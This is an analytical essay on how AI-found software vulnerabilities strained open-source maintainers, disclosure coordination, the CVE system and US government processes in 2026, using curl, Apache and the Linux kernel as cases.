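Until early 2026, curl's main problem was junk reports. The project paid people for finding flaws through a bug bounty, and some of them submitted flaws that a chatbot had made up. LWN, a Linux news site, lists what Stenberg tried in response. He added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banning offenders did little because they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming worked only to some degree. curl ended the bounty in January. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project had concluded that rewards gave people too much incentive to invent problems.

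By April the junk reports had stopped. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% or 16% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI tools became common. Better models are a likelier explanation than the end of the bounty, because people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend in an informal poll.

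The good reports were harder to deal with because nobody could dismiss them at a glance, and they came about twice as fast as in 2025. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in late May that curl was getting more than one a day and that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, a weekly e-mail, Stenberg described apologising to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, then spent a week on curl's code and reported 22 more issues. By 12 June, curl had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

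curl's maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to features they had neglected. The rules for organisations that issue CVE numbers require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case came up. Stenberg knew of no attack that the pause had made possible, though he admitted that it was too early to be sure.

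The pause helped the maintainers more than it reduced the supply of flaws. On 24 August only three confirmed flaws were waiting for the next release, compared with 18 in mid-June. By October 22 were waiting, one of them serious enough for curl to bring the release forward by a few weeks. In April Stenberg guessed that curl might publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by mid-November the project had confirmed 81.

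Since 26 October, curl has asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped outsiders would help assess the reports and check the fixes, but he did not expect each report to take less work. He accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, and kept high- and critical-severity flaws private for that reason.

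The Linux kernel's security team has had a similar increase, from two or three reports a week two years ago to five to ten a day now, most of them valid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux security list almost unmanageable*.

### Slowing down

By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Others wanted them faster, and Anthropic had passed on 1,129 findings without checking them first, at maintainers' request. Anthropic's policy now provides for pacing, in which the operator agrees on a rate with each project before sending it a large batch. Stenberg paced curl's 45 findings himself, filing them in the tracker over several days to soften the impact on his colleagues.

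Suppose a volunteer has eight hours a week for security, and needs two hours to check a report and six more to fix a serious flaw. An operator has 40 findings, four of them serious. If the operator sends all 40 at once and the volunteer checks every one before fixing anything, the checking takes ten weeks and the last serious fix is ready after 13 weeks, one day past a 90-day deadline. If the operator sends the four serious findings first, the volunteer can check and fix them in four weeks, within even a 30-day deadline.

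That gain comes from the order, though, and the operator could get it just by labelling the four, as long as the labels were right and the volunteer trusted them. Holding back the other 36 gives the volunteer a shorter list to worry about and deadlines that start later, but it doesn't get those flaws fixed any sooner. It also means the volunteer can't notice that ten of the findings have the same cause, switch off a risky feature or spot a dangerous flaw that the operator has rated too low.

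In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws that it considered high or critical in severity and hadn't yet reported, more than the 530 it had reported. It said it wanted to report them as quickly as possible, but acknowledged that even its current pace was adding to an overloaded system. Hiring more reviewers would have moved many of those flaws into the maintainers' queue without getting them fixed.

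An operator could at least tell each project how many findings it is holding and how serious they look. This would reveal little to an attacker and would let maintainers decide how much they can take on. A project with a release coming up might ask for all the findings, while one whose only maintainer is on holiday might ask for just the critical ones.

### Which flaw goes first

Whoever sets the order of repairs has to weigh how much harm each flaw causes against how long it takes to fix. Suppose flaw A causes expected harm *h*<sub>A</sub> each day it remains unfixed and takes *t*<sub>A</sub> days to fix, with *h*<sub>B</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> for flaw B. Fixing A first makes B wait *t*<sub>A</sub> days longer, which adds expected harm of *h*<sub>B</sub>*t*<sub>A</sub>. Fixing B first adds *h*<sub>A</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub>. A should therefore go first if *h*<sub>A</sub>/*t*<sub>A</sub> is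 greater than *h*<sub>B</sub>/*t*<sub>B</sub>, that is, if it causes more daily harm per day of repair work.

Maintainers can sometimes reduce total harm by fixing a lesser flaw before a critical one. If the critical flaw causes 10 units of harm a day and takes ten days to fix, while the lesser flaw causes 3 units a day and takes one day, fixing the lesser flaw first reduces the total harm from 133 units to 113.

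The daily harm from an unfixed flaw depends on how much damage an attack would do, how many systems attackers can reach and how likely they are to know about the flaw. Ordering the queue by only one of these, or by ease of repair, is simpler but leaves out the other factors.

| Order by | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The flaws that could do the most damage don't wait | A severe flaw may be in code that attackers can't reach |
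| Exposure | Protects widely used, reachable systems early | The operator may not know how people run the software |
| Likelihood of rediscovery | Gets ahead of attackers | Hard to estimate for a single flaw |
| Ease of repair | Closes the most flaws in the least time | Difficult flaws wait longest, however dangerous |

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, considers both severity and exposure when setting priorities. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes ordering reports by what a maintainer should deal with soonest, given how people deploy the software. The paper argues that a severe flaw in code nobody reaches shouldn't be the first thing a volunteer spends free time on.

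To estimate how likely others are to find the same flaw, an operator with an unreleased model could run a cheaper public model on the same code. If the public model finds the flaw, an attacker could too, and the report should go out early. A miss would be weaker evidence that attackers won't find it, because results vary between runs.

Ease of repair is a sensible tie-breaker when deciding which flaws to report first, but it can be misused. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of its impact than the number of confirmed flaws. That count gives a one-line fix the same weight as a month of redesign, so an operator could make itself look more effective by reporting the easy flaws first. Anthropic's stated preference for severe flaws works against this.

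### Help with the repairs

curl's experience with OSS Scanner, the service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that enrol, is the most detailed public test of whether maintainers can use such reports. Stenberg and his colleagues agreed that five of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities were real, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs at all. The last had things backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

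Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity flaw, which explains some of the disagreement.

The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) warned of an "80% invalid rate at scale", based on an earlier result in which curl accepted one of five Mythos findings as a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to support that claim, and in the larger sample, most of the findings rejected as vulnerabilities were still bugs that curl wanted to fix.

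Thirteen days after the e-mail arrived, curl had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems. Some of the attached patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix. curl doesn't accept vulnerability reports by e-mail because it loses track of them, so Stenberg also had to turn the attachment into separate tracker entries, partly by hand. He has said curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

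Patches attached to reports seem to help most when the recipient can simply apply them. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its scanner for companies' own code, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Over several months, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The flaws may also have differed in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that drafting a patch is no longer the slowest part of fixing a flaw.

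A finder can also supply people to help maintainers. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits Aisle, a security company that uses AI, with 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than anyone else has found. Aisle's employees have also written several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg has only praise for the arrangement and largely credits the company's "team of skilled humans". It is unclear from one good partnership how this would work for hundreds of projects, since Aisle's engineers spent a lot of time on curl alone.

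The Apache Software Foundation tried to improve the reports before anyone had to read them. It asked its projects to write threat models, which describe what the software should protect against and what it deliberately leaves to whoever runs it. Volunteers from 75 project committees wrote them for more than 180 code repositories. In August 2026 the foundation scanned 230 repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5. Scans that used a threat model cost about a fifth less because Mythos did less work rediscovering known design decisions. Maintainers also didn't have to reject findings that the project had already ruled out.

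The foundation reports few false positives, and it attached a separately reviewed patch to each critical flaw. It hasn't published how many flaws the scans found or how many the projects have fixed, so the saving in scanning costs is the only measured benefit so far.

Free access to a model lets maintainers find flaws before strangers report them. According to Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Anthropic offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation as part of Project Glasswing. More than two weeks after Glasswing launched, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026* wrote that he was still waiting for the access he had been promised for curl.

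By 24 August, neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security was finding anything more in curl. The next day, Stenberg posted that Aisle had sent 29 reports. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that six of them received CVE numbers. Fort works for Aisle and has a product to promote, but Stenberg's public posts support the main point that two leading tools can find nothing more in a project that still has plenty to fix.

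### Who pays

Operators pay to find the flaws, and on the reviewed route Anthropic also hires firms to check them. With OSS Scanner, maintainers do the checking. In both cases, maintainers do most of the repairs, whether or not anyone pays them.

Operators have begun to contribute. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) puts the company's direct donations to open-source security organisations at $4 million. *Policy Pulse* reports a $1.5 million gift to the Apache Software Foundation, which may be part of that sum. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and triage reports.

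A much larger sum, $35 million, comes as credits for using Claude. The credits will go to organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching, or try to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic hadn't named any recipients when it announced the fund in August. Credits can pay for drafting and testing patches, but not for the days a maintainer spends deciding whether a patch is right. They also cost Anthropic less than the same amount in cash if it has spare computing capacity.

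According to Tom's Hardware, Torvalds has told people who use AI to find kernel bugs to write the fix as well, so that they contribute more than the model's output. Finders decide how many reports to send, so making them share the repair work would discourage them from sending more than a project can handle. But finders didn't create the flaws, and a small research group that had to fix everything it found might stop looking or stop reporting.

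The companies that build products on free software have a stronger reason to pay, since they save the cost of writing it themselves. So far, the curl project has found it hard to turn that dependence into money, even though Stenberg estimates that its code runs in 30 billion installations. Paying customers still received support during the July pause, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

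## Coordination when several finders or many projects are involved

Anthropic, OpenAI and Aisle all searched curl's code in 2026. If two of them find the same flaw, curl's maintainers get two reports, perhaps with different deadlines, and neither finder knows about the other's report. If Anthropic and Project Zero both reported the same serious flaw in January 2027, it would have one deadline of 30 days and another of 90.

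A second finder can end an embargo without meaning to. After Google's engineers reported the Heartbleed flaw, OpenSSL planned to release its fix on 9 April 2014. On 7 April, OpenSSL received a report of the same flaw from the Finnish security firm Codenomicon, through Finland's national cybersecurity centre. OpenSSL released the fix that day, reasoning that two discoveries at once made waiting more dangerous.

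A different problem arises when many products contain the same code. FatFs is a small library for reading memory cards and similar storage, and manufacturers have built it into security cameras, drones, industrial controllers and cryptocurrency wallets. In 2026 the security firm runZero published seven flaws in it. *Policy Pulse* reports that the library's maintainer didn't respond, so every manufacturer had to write its own fix.

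Unrelated projects can also have the same flaw. In 2018 the security firm Snyk described Zip Slip, a flaw in how programs unpack archives. The programs didn't check the file names inside an archive, so an attacker could choose a name that placed a file outside the intended folder. Snyk found the flaw in thousands of projects. Many developers had written their own unpacking code or copied a faulty example from a website, so no single maintainer could fix the flaw for everyone.

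### How a group agrees on a date

Older disclosure practice assumed one finder and one vendor. Security Magazine reported that FIRST, the association of security response teams, updated its multi-party guidelines because that assumption did not suit open-source development and long supply chains. A draft from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that worked on the guidelines with FIRST, covers scenarios ranging from a report that turns out to involve no flaw to a case where some details become public. FIRST advises the parties to prepare for an early leak and to bring in a coordinator when they need one.

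The first step is to work out who is affected. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of the Linux company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and missing identifiers make it hard to trace a flaw in a shared component to the products that contain it. A finder can search public code for copies of a library but can't see the code in most commercial products.

CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends that the finder and the first vendor or maintainer agree on a publication date before inviting anyone else, because a small group reaches agreement more easily and newcomers tend to accept a date that others have already settled. They should then invite all known vendors of affected software, but each vendor should accept the embargo before it sees the report and can ask for a different date afterwards. If the group can't agree, it may appoint a case lead,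 often an outside coordinator.

Recipients also need to know what to do if information leaks. Under CNCF's *Embargo Policy*, a template for cloud software projects, anyone who accidentally shares embargoed information must tell the project's security contacts exactly what leaked and to whom. Participants prepare their fixes during the embargo and, if it holds, publish together.

Vultron is an attempt to turn these customs into a protocol that different organisations' software could follow. Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, models each participant with three state machines, which are lists of possible situations and the permitted moves between them:

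- The report can be new, valid, invalid, accepted for work, deferred or closed.
- The embargo can be absent, proposed, active, under revision or over.
- The state of the case depends on six facts: whether the vendor knows about the flaw, has a fix and has deployed it, and whether the public knows, an exploit is public and attacks have begun.

A vendor must know about a flaw before it can fix it, and must fix it before it can deploy the fix, so the first three facts allow only four combinations. The other three can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations, so a case has 4 × 8 = 32 possible states. When a case involves several vendors, each progresses towards a fix separately, but the facts about publication and attacks are the same for all of them. If one participant publishes the flaw, it becomes public even for vendors that are still working on a fix.

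Participants keep each other up to date with standard messages. Carnegie Mellon University's *Vultron Update* (2023) lists types including messages that acknowledge or defer a report, accept or reject a revised embargo, end an embargo, and warn that an exploit is public or that attacks have begun. A vendor's software could respond to a warning of attacks by alerting the vendor's engineers and bringing forward the release, without waiting for someone to read an e-mail.

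Vultron's rule for conflicting deadlines is also to accept the shortest and then negotiate for more time. CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes* treats an embargo as a series of one-day agreements. If one party will keep a secret for *n* days and another for *m*, they agree on every day up to the smaller number. A vendor that rejects 30 days because it wanted 90 may end up with no embargo, since the finder doesn't have to send the report.

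The rule can't force anyone to stay quiet, because an embargo is only an informal agreement. Vultron is a research project and, according to CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol*, is "not yet ready for production use". For now, people have to do most of this coordination by e-mail or on case-management websites.

### Two operators, one library, five vendors

Suppose operators A and B find the same flaw in an open-source library. A reports it on day 0 with a 30-day deadline, which expires on day 30. B reports it on day 10 with a 60-day deadline, which expires on day 70. Under Vultron's rule, the maintainer accepts the day 30 deadline and asks A for more time.

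When two operators report the same flaw, the embargo ends at whichever deadline comes first, so the operator with the shorter deadline may not be the first to publish. If A allows 30 days and B allows 60, A's deadline comes first only if A reports less than 30 days after B. For example, if B reports on day 0 and A on day 40, B's deadline falls on day 60 and A's on day 70.

In the original case, the maintainer has a fix by day 10 and shares it privately with four of the five vendors that use the library. The fifth, a maker of office equipment, has a policy of publishing any flaw within seven days of hearing about it. CERT/CC allows the group to delay telling such a vendor, so the group waits until day 23 to tell it.

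| Vendor | Told on | Days needed | Ready on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Day 10 | 2 | Day 12 |
| Linux distributor | Day 10 | 5 | Day 15 |
| Phone maker | Day 10 | 18 | Day 28 |
| Office-equipment maker | Day 23 | 10 | Day 33 |
| Industrial-controller maker | Day 10 | 45 | Day 55 |

On day 30, three vendors are ready and two aren't. If A grants a 14-day extension, the office-equipment maker will be ready too, but the controller maker will need another 11 days after that. The office-equipment maker could have been ready by day 20 if it had accepted the group's embargo and heard about the flaw on day 10. CERT/CC asks vendors with short deadlines to consider accepting such embargoes.

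Waiting until day 70 would give all five vendors enough time, but attackers would have 40 more days to find the flaw, and B's report is a sign that others can find it. Whether to wait depends on how many people use the controllers and whether their owners can protect them another way.

The embargo could also break well before day 30. If the maintainer puts the fix in the library's public code on day 10, an attacker can study it, as SiCk did with Dirty Frag. An attacker can do the same if the Linux distributor releases its update on day 15, so vendors that finish early have to hold back their fixes or expose the others. A's own policy may also cause trouble. Anthropic, for example, aims to share details after 30 days or once a patch is out, "whichever comes first", although it normally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days. Under such a policy, a patch for the library can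 start publication while products that contain the library are still vulnerable.

An organisation that assigns CVE numbers may add another deadline. The security group for CPAN, a large collection of Perl software, assigns the numbers and publishes the records itself. CPANSec (2026) cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14, partly because many security specialists regard flaws that AI can find as effectively public. If the library were on CPAN and the group confirmed B's report on day 10, it would by default publish on day 24, before either operator did.

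The worst outcome is that nobody connects the two reports. A might tell two of the vendors to prepare for day 30 while B tells the other three to prepare for day 70. When A publishes, B's three vendors lose 40 days of preparation. The maintainer could prevent this by telling each operator about the other, but a volunteer with dozens of unread reports may not notice that two of them describe the same flaw.

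### What operators promise, and who would do the work

When a maintainer has not replied for 15 days and Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator, the publication deadline stays the same. For a serious flaw under the 30-day rule, the coordinator would have 15 days to find someone responsible, contact the affected vendors and get a fix out, whereas CERT/CC normally allows 45 days.

Anthropic also aims to give maintainers information and support when it warns many projects about a shared mistake before publication. Such a mistake is harder to keep secret than a flaw in one library. If 300 maintainers each have an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. The first released fix also shows attackers what to look for, and an attacker with a capable model can then search the other 299 projects. The maintainers don't know each other and have no common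 release date, so Anthropic or a coordinator would have to set one.

Coordinators seem to have too few staff for this, judging by the few available figures. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, coordinates disclosures, as does CERT/CC. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs CISA's vulnerability response branch, said in August that her team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time, clearly more than it had been a year earlier. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the staff as limited but doesn't give a number.

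As of 2 November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. Those reports, all from one operator, number roughly four times CISA's caseload. They would add less work than that ratio suggests, because some were less than 15 days old and a coordinator could combine several about one project into a single case. But even a quarter of them would have roughly doubled the caseload.

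Better reporting software may help a little. On 17 September CISA replaced the CERT/CC platform it had used since 2020 with its own, VINCE-NT. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, lists the improvements as easier reporting, automated steps for publishing advisories and better support for cases with many parties. Even with these improvements, some maintainers will still not reply, and abandoned libraries will still have no one to write a fix.

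The software industry is also building its own coordinator. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a shared response team with a single disclosure process for critical open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are among its founding members, so it could notice when two of them report the same flaw. Its platform was due to start in September (Infosecurity Magazine, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, 2026). Less than two weeks before the announcement, the security firm Chainguard had launched a similar coalition called Athena (SecurityWeek, *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites*). The US government has a clearinghouse too, though experts expressed strong doubts about it to Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). If each of these receives different reports,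 they will need a way to find duplicates among themselves.

### Who hands out the numbers

CVE numbers let people in different organisations confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign them, each within a certain area, such as a company's own products. Organisations called Roots recruit and supervise groups of these authorities. CISA, which funds the programme, and MITRE, the non-profit that runs it, are at the top of the hierarchy. Authorities of last resort handle flaws that no other authority covers.

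The CVE programme recently gave Anthropic and OpenAI temporary authority to number flaws that their models find in some software made by others. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the conditions for a six-month trial. A person must validate each finding, and the AI company can't assign a number if the supplier is itself a numbering authority. Other suppliers can choose an authority, but if none has assigned a number within 72 hours, the AI company may do so and publish the record. The company must also notify the supplier before any public disclosure and avoid exposing unfixed flaws, so the 72-hour limit presumably determines who numbers a flaw, not how long it stays secret.

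Anthropic and OpenAI must also check for duplicates. Each can search the public records and its own findings, but not the other's secret ones, so they could still give the same flaw two CVE numbers. In August the CVE Program's board decided to set up a small group to review duplicates, credit and the boundaries between authorities, according to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

The CVE numbering system was already under strain. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that FIRST expects about 66,000 CVE records in 2026. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 by August. At the July forum, some participants said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before. A CISA official also described flaws in abandoned projects that no authority clearly covers.

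Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVE records from one source and found that AI had invented 54 of the flaws. The invented flaws still reached the US National Vulnerability Database. Like duplicates, they waste the time of people who check them, but they can also send administrators looking for a fix that doesn't exist.

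Experts disagree about whether the programme can keep up. Katie Noble of Intel, who sits on its board, told a conference in August that she didn't think it could. Cerkovnik was confident it would find a way to grow. At the forum, the security researcher Jerry Gamblin argued that a long catalogue isn't a crisis, because CVE exists to name flaws and only a small fraction need urgent action. Anthropic's figures fit the more relaxed view so far, since its nearly 38,000 candidates had led to only 230 CVE records by November. But the backlog may have formed earlier, among the people who check and fix the flaws.

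The US standards agency, NIST, runs the National Vulnerability Database and adds details to CVE records, such as severity scores and lists of affected products. It no longer tries to do this for every record and now selects them by risk, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. An inspector general's report on the database's management required an action plan by 25 July, and NIST then asked the public how AI could help, with comments due by 13 October, according to todb (2026), in *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*. In the meantime, a minor flaw may have a CVE number but none of the product details that scanning tools need.

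Europe is taking on more of the CVE numbering. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became a numbering authority in 2024 and a Root in November 2025, and it appointed a Dutch company, VulNow, as a numbering authority on 1 July 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that ENISA now wants to join CISA and MITRE at the top level. ENISA also runs a European database that uses CVE numbers, so a flaw doesn't need a separate European name.

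The programme still depends heavily on one American contract. MITRE's $57.8 million agreement nearly lapsed in April 2025 before CISA extended it (The Record, 2025). In January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO (2026).

Two Democratic members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have written the programme into US law, given CISA a formal role and created a 15-member board to set policy. The House Rules Committee didn't select the amendment, so the full House didn't vote on it in July. Cerkovnik welcomed the idea of legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could make the programme harder to adapt, for example by restricting who can join its boards when it needs people who understand AI.

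### Comparing secrets without revealing them

A CVE number can't help two operators find duplicates while both still keep their findings secret. Exchanging lists would be the simplest solution, but each operator would then hold the other's unfixed flaws, and a break-in at either could expose both collections. The operators are also competitors, and may have promised maintainers not to share the details. Anthropic's policy doesn't mention comparing findings with other operators.

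The operators could instead exchange hashes, which are short strings computed from text. The same text always gives the same hash, but two reports of the same flaw will use different words, so their hashes won't match. The operators would first have to reduce each finding to a standard label, such as the library, function and type of mistake, before hashing it.

However, standard labels are easy to guess. A library with 5,000 functions and 20 common types of mistake has only 100,000 possible labels. An ordinary computer can fingerprint all of them in less than a second and check which ones are on the other operator's list.

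Private set intersection, a well-known cryptographic method, avoids this weakness. Operator A converts each label *x* into a number *H*(*x*) and raises it to a secret power *a*, using a kind of arithmetic in which powers are easy to calculate but very hard to undo. It sends the results to operator B, which raises them to its own secret power *b*. B converts its own labels in the same way, raises them to *b*, and sends them to A, which raises them to *a*. Because (*H*(*x*)^*a*)^*b* = (*H*(*x*)^*b*)^*a*, a label that both operators hold produces the same final number. Each operator can see which findings they share and how many the other has, but not what the other's remaining findings are.

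A dishonest operator could still enter all 100,000 labels as if they were its own findings, and every flaw the other operator had found in that library would then show up as a match. Limiting the number of entries would make this harder. A coordinator could also require a working demonstration of each flaw before approving the entry, but it would then learn about the flaws and need staff to check the demonstrations.

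Labels for the same flaw may also fail to match. One model might name the function where the program crashes, while another names the function that miscalculated a length beforehand. Operators could give each finding several labels to catch more duplicates, but this would also produce more false matches. Even then, two findings with no matching labels could still describe the same flaw.

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes a related system in which organisations exchange signed messages and fingerprints but keep the raw evidence to themselves. In a test with made-up cases and no real disclosures, it accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. Organisations can use the fingerprints to check that nobody has altered the evidence since a person approved it, but not to detect that two operators have separately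 found the same flaw.

Once both operators have reported a flaw, the maintainer can compare the reports without any cryptography. If one fix stops both demonstrations from working, the reports probably describe the same flaw, though a broad fix can also block two different ones. Software could run this test automatically and save maintainers some reading. The test can't help with the tens of thousands of candidates that operators haven't reported, for which a private comparison would be most useful. If Anthropic and OpenAI found that they held many of the same unreported flaws, they would have good reason to think attackers could find those flaws too, and to report them first.

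## What governments are told, and what they may ask for

A government that learns of an unfixed flaw can help fix it or use it to break into the computers of criminals and other states. It can't do both for long, because the flaw is useless to spies once their targets have installed a fix. This gives governments a conflict of interest that a hospital with advance notice doesn't have.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and also protects the US government's most sensitive systems. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years with an attack tool called EternalBlue, and warned Microsoft only when it feared that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to lock computers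 in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Users' delay in installing the fix, which was two months old by then, was partly to blame, but an earlier warning would have given them years to install it.

### How the US government weighs its own flaws

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the flaw and whether they agree with the first agency's recommendation. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the Treasury, the Commerce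 Department and the CIA. The government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days of a decision to reveal a flaw, and the board each year reconsiders any flaw it decided to keep secret.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, what the flaw is worth to intelligence agencies and how likely others are to find it. The likelihood of others finding it may have changed most. Suppose an agency gains *v* a day from using a flaw, and the country would lose *h* a day if an adversary had it too. Keeping the flaw then makes sense only while *v* is greater than *h* multiplied by the chance that an adversary has found it. After a year, that chance is 5.7% at the rediscovery rate in the RAND study, but 81% if others find a third of all flaws within 90 days. At the higher rate, a flaw has to be worth about 14 times as much to the agency to justify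 keeping it that long. This calculation exaggerates the danger because it treats every rediscovery as an adversary's, but a higher rediscovery rate still weakens the case for keeping a flaw.

The process handles few flaws. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the first public report on it in 2025. According to the report, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which had first gone through the process in earlier years. The report didn't include the number they kept secret. In 2026, Anthropic was sending maintainers about 39 reports every two days.

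The process doesn't cover flaws known only to a private operator. If an operator shares one with an agency, the charter could apply, because it covers flaws the government learns about as well as those it discovers. But the charter exempts flaws from security researchers that an agency intends to disclose quickly, and it lets agreements with private partners limit what the government may reveal. The board mainly decides whether to tell the vendor, so it has little left to decide if the operator has already done that. The charter also has no general ban on using the flaw before people have installed the fix.

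### The clearinghouse

President Trump signed an order on AI and security on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the White House's national cyber director. The clearinghouse has three tasks:

- It coordinates the search for flaws, so that participants don't all scan the same software.
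- It finds flaws itself and checks whether reported ones are real.
- It decides which fixes are most urgent and helps to distribute them.

AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The order doesn't require operators to hand over their findings or vendors to fix anything. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Project Glasswing mostly left out these kinds of organisation at first.

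K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that the White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. That was 12 days after the deadline, though the clearinghouse may have started work earlier. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating, housed in the Treasury with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. According to CyberScoop, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving information about flaws and ranking patches.

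Open-source organisations and infrastructure companies are taking part, but the government didn't name them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Anthropic was expected to join. The administration also hadn't specified who would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. These omissions are serious because Gold Eagle may hold details of unfixed flaws from several companies at once. Despite their doubts, the experts who spoke to Geller in August thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

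The order doesn't prohibit agencies from using shared flaws to attack someone. The NSA helps shape the clearinghouse, and the order doesn't separate the NSA's defensive staff from those who break into foreign systems. A company that objected would have little recourse under the order, which creates no rights enforceable against the government. Classified rules may limit what the NSA does with these flaws, but an operator deciding whether to share thousands of findings can't rely on rules it hasn't seen.

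Influence within the government has since shifted towards the intelligence agencies. In October the president set up an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CISA, the civilian agency that normally works with vendors and infrastructure companies, had no visible role in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

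### Access to the models

The June order also covers the models that find the flaws. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement under which AI companies let the government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to qualify. The government can also help choose the partners that get early access.

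A month's use of a new model may matter more to the NSA than any list of flaws, because an agency could use the model to search whatever software it liked. Unlike the clearinghouse provisions, this part of the order calls for restrictions on use, along with confidentiality and protection against insider threats, but it leaves the details to be negotiated. Any new flaw an agency found this way would be the government's own discovery, so the Vulnerabilities Equities Process should apply.

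Later that June, the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. These limited who could use the models but didn't require Anthropic to report flaws to the state. The restrictions are in tension with the order, which disclaims any mandatory licence for releasing a model, but they are legally compatible with it because the disclaimer covers only its own section and leaves agencies the powers they have under other laws. Defenders abroad who lose access to a model lose a way to find flaws in their own software before someone else does.

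The government may have gone further in private. VandeHei writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or give the reasons. If the account is right, the order is less voluntary in practice than its terms suggest, because a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release will find it hard to refuse a request about its findings.

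### What China and the EU require

Since 1 September 2021, China has required vendors that learn of a flaw in their own network products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must include the affected versions, the technical characteristics and the likely harm. The duty applies even if no attacker is using the flaw and no fix exists. The state can therefore hold the details for weeks before users can protect themselves.

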